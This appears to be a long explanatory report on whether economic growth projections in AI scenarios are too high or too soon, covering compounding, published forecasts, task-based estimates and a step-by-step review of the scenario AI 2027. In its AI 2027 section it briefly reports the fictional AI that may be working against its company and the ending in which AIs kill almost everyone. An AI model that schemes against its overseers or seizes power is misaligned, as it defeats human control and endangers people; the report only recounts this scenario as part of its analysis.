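# Are the economic growth projections in AI scenarios too optimistic?

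## Growth rates, levels and what AI scenarios claim

AI scenarios describe how artificial intelligence may develop over the coming years and how it may change the world. Many of them project economic growth of 10%, 30% or more a year in countries whose output has long grown by about 2%. Many economists expect far less, at most an extra percentage point of growth. Here, a projection is "too optimistic" if the growth it describes is too high or too soon, regardless of whether such an economy would be a good one to live in.

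### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for sale or through government in a year, a little over $30 trillion in the United States. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in that output, adjusted for inflation. Household use of AI lies largely outside GDP, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute.

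An economy can grow just because more people work. Labor productivity, which is output per hour of work, removes that effect, but it still rises when each worker gets more machines. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. TFP growth is the part of economic growth that does not come from extra labor or capital.

One forecast can therefore yield several numbers. Economists at the OECD expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, which in their model corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth. The gap can be wider for GDP. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 extra points of productivity growth a year for a decade and found that GDP ended up almost 30% higher. The extra productivity growth alone would compound to about 16%, but better technology also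 draws in investment.

The last term is the labor share of income, the part of the economy's income that goes to workers. In the United States it is about 60%, and the owners of capital get the rest. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but the labor share falls to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI.

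### Compounding

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from the level instead: decide how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, then work out the growth rate. If output multiplies by *M* over *T* years, the yearly rate is

*g* = *M*^(1/*T*) − 1.

An economy must grow 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, and 16.6% a year to become ten times as rich. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make it a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

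| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8 times | 66 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

In the lower rows, even rounding can cause large errors. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, describes 20% growth as three doublings a decade, which would leave children about 500 times richer than their parents. Compounding 20% exactly over 30 years gives less than half that multiple.

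The table assumes that the fast rate starts at once, but growth would speed up gradually. Growth in later years would then have to be faster to reach the same level, and the headline rate for one of those years would overstate how far the economy has come. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to January 2030, but output by then is 40% higher than in mid-2026, an average of about 10% a year.

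Boosts to growth also differ in how long they last. If a technology makes the economy 15% more productive and takes ten years to spread, it adds about 1.4 points to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, and it needs a continuing source, such as faster research. In a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined a level effect of 18% over a decade with a growth effect of one point a year, which persists because AI speeds up innovation. Output nearly doubles over 20 years in their scenario, compared with a rise of a third in the official projection they started from.

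### What economies have done before

American income per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, which is the 2% row of the table. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, stretches the record further and finds growth per person at the technological frontier constant for 150 years, a period that takes in electricity, cars and computers. (Over 10,000 years, Davidson adds, world growth has accelerated a great deal, so the steadiness depends on the window.)

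Total GDP has at times grown faster, partly because the population did. US GDP growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The best year of the 1990s internet boom was 1999, when GDP grew 4.7%. Growth has not averaged more than 3.5% a year over any ten-year period since 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study. Government and private forecasters mostly expect about 2% a year for the rest of this decade.

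China, Japan and South Korea each sustained growth of 7% a year for long stretches, and peak years in East Asia reached about 12%. But those countries were catching up by adopting methods and machines that richer countries already had. The United States has no more advanced economy to copy, so the East Asian record shows that an economy can physically build and reorganize at that speed, but not where the new technology would come from. The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year, which no large economy on record has come near sustaining for years. Davidson defines the term by growth in world output, which is now about a tenth of that rate.

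### The range of published figures

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts with their assumptions. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) charts nine forecasts as paths for American GDP.

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is at the low end. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the savings on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other inputs into the same formula and got an estimate roughly ten times as high. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the bank Goldman Sachs also built their estimates from tasks. The high-end projections come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; and two models in which machines can eventually do all work,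 one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the other, GATE, by the research group Epoch AI. In the table, "added" means percentage points on top of growth without AI, and "total" means the growth rate itself.

| Source | Published | Figure per year | Added or total | Measure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 points | Added | TFP | 10 years |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 points | Added | Productivity and GDP | To 2035 |
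| OECD | December 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points | Added | TFP | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 0.68–1.3 points | Added | Productivity | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Just under 1.5 points | Added | Labor productivity | 10 years after wide adoption |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | March 2026 | 2.5% | Total | GDP | 2030 and 2050 |
| Moll and Imas, "reasonable baseline" | September 2026 | 4–5% | Total | GDP | 10–15 years |
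| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | September 2026 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Total | GDP | Year to January 2030 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10–15% | Total | GDP | None quoted |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | About 18% | Total | Output | Full automation within 20 years |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 30% "and beyond" | Total | Economic growth | The decade ahead |
| Epoch AI, GATE default | March 2025 | 30% | Total | World output | By 2035 |

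The "added or total" column matters because Cunningham's own table appears to mix the two. Its single column for "annual excess growth" includes Korinek and Suh's 18% and Epoch's 30%, although the summaries further down the page describe both as growth rates. The excess would be about 16 and 27 percentage points. Shenk puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, apparently by dividing 18 by 0.71. But 0.71% is Acemoglu's total for ten years, while 18% is the growth of a single year. The ratio of the annual rates is above 200. Shenk's headline figure, a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, is only plausible as a running total, because ten years of 30% growth would take a $30 trillion economy to about $410 trillion a year.

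Differences in time horizon cause similar trouble. Goldman's 1.5 points apply to the decade after widespread adoption, whenever that comes. *AI and GDP Great Unlock on the Horizon*, an investor presentation (Cook, 2026), cites a newer Goldman projection in which AI adds roughly 0.3 points through the early 2030s. Both numbers could be right because they cover different years. Some claims don't specify how quickly the growth would happen. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas recommends "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, without saying how long each doubling would take. Moll and Imas read this as 100% growth a year, but three doublings spread over the decade would need only 23% a year.

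### Stories, models and forecasts

The rows of the table also come from different kinds of document, and a growth rate means something different in each.

A narrative scenario describes one sequence of events, usually with dates. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known example. It includes its growth figures because earlier events in the story seem to lead to them. A reader therefore has to check each step separately, and a long sequence can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely.

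An economic model's output depends on its assumptions. Korinek and colleagues ran their model three times, changing how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities. RAND, the American policy research organization, gave the same warning about two modeled futures, "Agent World" and "Tool World", in which embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. The clearest case is GATE, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. He explains that the model produces that growth with some reasonable inputs, but that the model itself may be wrong.

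These warnings are quickly lost when the figures are reported. Anthropic's extreme scenario implies a US GDP of $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest one. In October 2026, The News International reported the top figure in *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). The full headline ended with the words "Anthropic model forecasts".

A probability forecast states how likely an outcome is, so it can later be judged against what happened. Karger and colleagues asked economists for a range as well as a best guess, and for the chance of each of three speeds of AI progress. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Many of the most quoted statements fit none of these types. Amodei thinks AI *could* push growth to 10–15%, and Aschenbrenner says growth *could* reach 30% in the decade he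 describes. Neither statement gives a probability, so someone who put the chance at one in twenty could say the same.

### Capability and its effect on output

Critics who call a growth projection too optimistic may doubt that AI will become so capable so soon, or they may accept that it will but doubt that it would raise output by nearly as much as projected. Evidence on one question does little to settle the other. For example, a new model's ability to prove hard theorems is evidence about capability, but it is little help in predicting how fast hospitals and building firms will change the way they work.

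The survey by Karger and colleagues separates AI progress from its effect on growth by asking for GDP growth forecasts at a given level of AI. In its "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The median economist forecasts 3.5% growth in that scenario. Narrative scenarios assume similar technology but project growth several times as high.

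Researchers disagree about whether experts differ mainly over the pace of AI progress or over its economic effects. Karger and colleagues credit Cunningham with the clearest statement of the first view, but their own breakdown of the variation in long-run forecasts attributes most of it to different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy. This is decent evidence, though the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both accept the "rapid" scenario may expect very different AI capabilities by 2050, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

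Models also differ on the effect, though by less. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, automating nine-tenths of them, and growth reaches 15%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, growth may exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. Both results are far above the growth the median economist expects from AI that can do more than either case requires. Moll and Imas agree with the technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they side with the economists on output and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

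## How narrative scenarios get from automated AI research to a booming economy

Narrative scenarios start from AI much like that in the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues and reach an economy that doubles in about a year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the steps in between. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, until October 2027, when the company has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it. The economy booms in both of the story's endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the AI, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts that AI down, and a small committee of officials and executives stays in control.

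### From data centers to faster research

In the first step of the scenario, AI companies triple their revenue during 2025, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centers that draw 2 gigawatts of power. It uses this computing power, or compute, mainly to build AIs that are good at AI research.

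Kokotajlo and colleagues use a research progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, Agent-3 takes over all coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, but the multiplier only rises to 4 because research involves more than coding. By September, the multiplier is 50. OpenBrain then has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast, but they are short of compute to run their experiments.

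A multiplier of 50 applies only to progress from better algorithms. In the scenario, that is about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from adding compute. The multiplier also measures only speed, and faster research can still reach its limits. If ordinary researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

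In this part of the chain, faster research contributes to GDP growth indirectly, by leading sooner to AIs that can do other work.

### From research to jobs

In July 2027 OpenBrain starts selling a cheap version of Agent-3 that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. By October, according to a footnote, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year, and economists still disagree about AI's effects.

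In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. If the scenario's "remote work" means all of those, AI has taken over about 9% of jobs, or some 15 million, while the number of unemployed people has risen by fewer than 2 million over the past year. (The gap is smaller if "remote work" means only the jobs of people who really did work from home in 2024.) The other displaced workers must have found new work or stopped looking. American employers hire around five million people in an ordinary month, so the rest could have found jobs. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say only that AI has also created some new jobs. What displaced workers do next has a large effect on output, because an economy gains little if AI does the work of 15 million people who then produce nothing else.

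The scenario first mentions GDP at the end of 2027, describing it as "ballooning" but giving no figures. The products on sale by then are apps and other software, and the robots have not yet arrived.

### From superintelligence to robot factories

In 2028 OpenBrain's AIs are far better than the best humans in every field. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, waive regulations in special economic zones so that AIs can direct factory construction. In the slowdown ending, which has the more detailed arithmetic, American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and can buy those plants with less than 1% of its shares. AI 2027 projects a million robots of all kinds a month by the middle of 2028. In the race ending, production reaches that level at the end of the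 year, and most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity.

If the zones in the race ending had to supply themselves, their economy would double in about a year. They grow faster than that because they can also buy from the ordinary economy and dismantle it for parts.

An appendix, nearly identical in both endings, defends these speeds. It starts from the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and assumes that a million superintelligences could run such a conversion about five times as fast, for example by telling each worker over the phone which piece to install where. This treats management as the main reason factories take so long to build. Better management would help less to the extent that the delays come from waiting for machine tools, power lines or ore.

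The authors estimate the doubling time by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons, judging by the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has a little over half the plant's floor area. The plant therefore makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself as quickly. The authors think even this estimate may be far too slow, since plants and insects can double in weeks.

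The car factory is weaker evidence than it looks, because it assembles steel, batteries and chips made in other plants, and cars cannot build a car factory. A self-copying economy would also have to reproduce the steelworks, chip plants and mines, so their weight should be counted too. The authors reply that the robot economy would rely on human suppliers at first and would have designed its own mines by the time it outgrew those suppliers. A car factory's weight is irrelevant to that argument, which is about what superintelligence could do.

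The same appendix contains the only figure for overall growth. Growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30, over a few years. The appendix puts the economy's present doubling time at 20 years, so the economy would come to double every seven or eight months. That is growth of about 200% a year, far above the threshold for explosive growth.

The timing is a separate problem. In both endings, growth is already "stratospheric" during 2028, within months of the first zones. But a robot economy that starts small takes time to show up in GDP, even when it grows very fast. Zones that made up 1% of output and doubled every year would need six or seven years to match the rest of the economy. A million new robots a month adds up to 12 million a year, in a country with about 160 million workers. The early boom must therefore come mostly from software and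 office work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Growth of about that size would be a reasonable reading of the first stage of AI 2027. Reaching 200% would take the robots and whatever else the superintelligences invent.

### Which steps have a model behind them

Kokotajlo and colleagues published separate research supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates its own research), AI goals and security, but none on the economy.

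| Step in *AI 2027* | Date | Figure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center spending | 2025 | $400 billion a year | Compute supplement |
| AI takes over all coding | March 2027 | Multiplier of 4 | Timelines and takeoff supplements |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Multiplier of 50 | Takeoff supplement |
| AI does remote work | October 2027 | 25% of 2024's remote jobs | Footnote without a calculation |
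| Robot production | 2028 | 1 million a month | Comparison with car output and wartime conversion |
| Robot economy | 2028 | Doubles in about a year or less | Short appendix, with links to outside reports |
| GDP | From December 2027 | "Stratospheric" growth | Narration, plus one sentence in the appendix |

The economic part of the story has less support than the parts before it. The outside reports include formal growth models, such as Davidson's, but those models describe what happens once machines can replace labor. They don't show that an economy could get there in the year after AI takes over AI research. AI 2027 calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and says the progress it places in 2027 could happen about five times slower or faster.

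### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) tells a shorter version of the same story. Automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, the resulting superintelligence solves robotics, and robot factories spread across the Nevada desert. The essay suggests that the economy could then grow by 30% a year, at the cautious end, or even double several times a year.

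Aschenbrenner supports this with economists' growth models and with a table by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the world economy's doubling time fell from hundreds of thousands of years among hunters to about 15 years in the industrial age. This pattern suggests that growth can jump again, but it doesn't show when, and three or four transitions are very few to extrapolate from.

The essay is more explicit than AI 2027 about what could hold GDP down. Aschenbrenner expects that laws may keep human doctors and lawyers in their jobs, and that society will resist the spread of robot factories. Explosive growth would then happen wherever people remove these barriers, which military competition might force them to do for weapons production. AI 2027 depicts a version of this in its special economic zones. In both works, the fastest growth depends on governments being frightened enough to suspend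 their own rules.

### The scenario's first two years

The early steps of the scenario have held up well. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This only roughly matches the scenario's $400 billion, because some of the money went on warehouses and offices, and other companies build data centers too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion over 2025, and that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute, close to OpenBrain's 2 gigawatts in the scenario. The scenario's valuation was too high. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, half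 of OpenBrain's $1 trillion.

AI improved more slowly than the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% that August. Their own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantities they had forecast advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Their qualitative predictions about what came next were more accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, co-author Scott Alexander credits the scenario with foreseeing how coding agents took over in early 2026.

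This record is some evidence for the steps from money to AI capability, but almost none for the growth figures, because the scenario includes no change in GDP before the end of 2027. The scenario's predictions for 2026 were a 30% rise in the stock market and trouble for junior programmers, both of which are compatible with 2% GDP growth.

### The dispute over dates

The most detailed critique of AI 2027 came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* is about the supplement that dates the superhuman coder. The supplement relies on "time horizons," a measure from the research group METR: the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete half of the time. Horizons had been doubling every few months. In one version of the authors' model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the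 first takes *T* months, then all of them together take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether today's AIs can do tasks that take an hour or a second. titotal argued that there was little evidence for such a curve, that it fitted METR's past data badly, and that the published description did not always match the code.

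Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, acknowledged and corrected several of the errors but defended the overall approach. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, repeats the basic argument for the curve in its newer *AI Futures Model* (2025). The argument is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, which the group interprets as an infinite horizon, so the trend has to bend upward at some point. This is a fair reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and a forecast for 2027 depends on both. Users of the new model can choose a plain exponential trend instead.

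The exchange does not address the economic part of the scenario. A reader could accept everything titotal wrote and still expect the economy to double yearly once superhuman coders exist, or reject it all and expect 3% growth. Other discussion has also focused on the technology. The published outline of AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, runs from time horizons to what misaligned AI does and has no heading on jobs, robots or growth. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the whole scenario a "work of fiction," as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

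### What the revisions changed

The older model gave a median date of 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder, and the December 2025 model gave 2032. The AI Futures Project says its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mainly because of better modeling. In particular, the group now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding, the period for which AI 2027 uses multipliers of 1.5 to 3.

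Four months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reversed some of the delay by moving the median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a July interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median for the harder milestone of automating all AI research.

None of these updates revised the growth rate, so they bear on whether the projections are too early, not on whether they are too high. AI 2027 has about 15 months between the superhuman coder and stratospheric growth. Adding that interval to the median Kokotajlo gave in April 2026 puts the growth in autumn 2029, and adding it to the December model's 2032 puts it in 2033 or later. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He therefore thought it more likely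 than not that this stage would take longer than in the story.

The December model leaves out general economic automation and the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Lifland mentions them only as a reason AI might improve faster than the model predicts, since a richer and more automated economy could supply more hardware. The document's one economic calculation is a projection of AI companies' revenue, which starts at about $20 billion in late 2025, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, most of today's world output, around the end of 2031.

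The group calls this extrapolation somewhat silly because every fast-growing technology sector has leveled off, but still gives the result some weight. The trend implies about $82 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone was at roughly $50 billion in late November, so the total may well be on course, although OpenAI's figure had hardly moved in two months (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). Revenue is also an unreliable guide to economic growth, because a company that replaces $1 million in wages with $1 million in AI spending adds to AI revenue without raising GDP.

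### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives figures for the boom, but it describes a future that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of such a deal at 5–20%.

Growth under this slowdown is faster than anything on record. Rodriguez and Cox report that GDP grows about 85% a year by 2032–33. In the mid-2030s governments pause AI at the level of top human experts. These AIs are like people, but cheaper and faster, and their number doubles once or twice a year. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting companies trade the rights to it. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

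Unlike AI 2027, this scenario draws on an economic model. According to a footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, and would have risen more if governments had not restricted AI and robot production. That is an average of 70% a year. The cap alone would allow ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth, so growth in the model is below the limit for part of the decade.

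In the scenario, the American government pays out most of the fees for compute and robot permits as a dividend to every adult. A summary on the trading site Webull puts the dividend at $45,000 per person in 2032 and $1 million in 2035, and the scenario's writers told the podcast Buying Into the Singularity that it reaches $10 million by 2040. With about 270 million American adults, the total rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, from $12 trillion to $270 trillion. An economy that doubles every year grows only eightfold in that time. Unless inflation accounts for the difference, the fees must take a much larger share of national income in 2035 than in 2032. This would fit the summary's claim that AI does 85% of labor by then, but it requires governments to tax the richest industry in history more heavily every year.

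Kokotajlo does not expect growth like this from existing AI. If development stopped at its July 2026 level, Kokotajlo thinks the result would be a transformation on the scale of the internet, spread over 20 years.

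## Counting automated tasks: from AI use to GDP

Most economists forecast AI's effect on growth by estimating how much of the economy's work people will do with AI or hand over to it, then multiplying that share by how much cheaper the work becomes. This method doesn't involve superintelligence or robot factories. Acemoglu gets a tiny effect this way, and the Anthropic scenario in which the economy grows by 15% a year uses the same multiplication.

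### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes one part of the economy cheaper, TFP rises by the cost saving times that part's share of GDP. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this to tasks, the separate pieces of work that make up jobs. If task *i* accounts for a share *s*ᵢ of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a fraction *c*ᵢ, then

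Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ = share of GDP affected × average cost saving.

Here Δ ln is the change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is nearly the same as the percentage change.

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a quarter. The economy can now produce everything it did before with 0.5% less labor and capital, so TFP is 0.5% higher. Bookkeepers will also change jobs and customers will buy different things, but under the theorem, a forecaster can ignore these shifts. In an efficient, competitive economy, the last hour of work adds about the same value in every job, so moving a few hours between jobs hardly changes total output.

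The theorem also implies that AI can raise TFP a lot only by making a large part of the economy's work much cheaper. If people wanted no more bookkeeping than before, making it free would raise TFP by only about 2%.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu's estimate depends on how much work AI could affect, how much of that work is worth doing with AI, how much labor cost AI saves, and what share of total cost is labor.

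The exposed share of 20% comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate some 19,000 tasks from an American database of occupations by the share of each task that AI, or software built on it, could do. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if its rating is above 50%, and weights occupations by their total wages.

For the next input, Acemoglu uses a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, which found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies this to all AI for lack of another source and admits that it is a questionable step. The labor saving of 27% is the average from two experiments. In one, professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems 14% faster. Labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work. Together,

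0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. (The 0.71% in the April 2024 draft is the same product with a labor share of 57%.)

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. About 27% of the exposed work is harder, such as advising, diagnosing or hiring. Assuming that AI saves only 7% of labor costs on this harder work reduces the total to 0.53%. More optimistic assumptions don't raise the estimate much. Adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster gives 0.89%, and assuming that the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year gives about 0.9%.

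GDP rises somewhat more than TFP because a more productive economy also invests more. If capital grows in line with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, which Acemoglu puts at 43%. That gives 0.66% / 0.57, or 1.16%, over the whole decade.

Acemoglu has barely changed the forecast since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports it as roughly 0.55% over ten years.

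### The same formula, ten times the result

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and replace the inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068.

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table follows MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers choose their own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
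|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed work worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Differences in exposure account for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and differences in the profitable share for another third. Using Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure in Acemoglu's formula, with everything else unchanged, would triple the gain to 2%.

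The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. Studies that rate tasks one by one, including another that Aghion and Bunel cite, find 18.5% to 20%. The 60% probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly, yet Aghion and Bunel multiply it by the savings found in experiments on tasks that suit AI well. Their result was probably too high for the AI of 2024.

But 20% now looks low as a limit for the next decade. According to Korinek and colleagues, by late 2025 people were already making significant use of Anthropic's Claude for tasks that made up about 14% of American work, even with assistance counted at half weight. Raters who had the AI of 2023 in mind could not have known what later systems would do.

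Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. They point out that Acemoglu's 23% is the share at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They assume instead that costs fall by 22% a year, the recent trend for computing, which raises the share to about 50%. Acemoglu replies that halving the price of chips does not halve the cost of using AI, since firms also pay for data and programming. This is a good reason to expect costs to fall more slowly, but it hardly justifies assuming they won't fall at all. A vision system also usually has to be set up for one job, whereas the same language model can write, translate and program.

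Other forecasters have copied the 23% figure. According to Cunningham's summaries, it appears in the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and in the Penn Wharton forecast. The low forecasts therefore agree partly because they share an input, and an error in that input would bias them all in the same direction.

Economists at the OECD instead work industry by industry, which captures differences between sectors such as finance and construction. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, cover 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, up from a maximum of 0.6 in their 2024 estimates. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in countries like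 the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries like Italy and Japan.

### The Anthropic model

Korinek and colleagues use the same theorem for their three scenarios, but let the inputs change over time. They call the exposed share *m*. Diffusion, *d*, is how often people actually use AI when such a task comes up. The gain per task, *a*, is the fall in the logarithm of its cost, so *a* = 0.30 means that the task becomes 26% cheaper. Since labor earns 60% of income,

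Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, *m* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, *d* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Work done with AI, *m* × *d* | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a* | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
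| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The no-AI path is the course the economy would have taken without AI, with GDP growing 2% a year.

The modest scenario has nearly the same exposure, use and savings as Acemoglu's forecast, but the gain arrives by 2030 instead of 2034. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of all work, the same share that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply (0.60 × 0.50). The TFP gain is about twice theirs because AI saves more on each task, and the gain comes in much less time.

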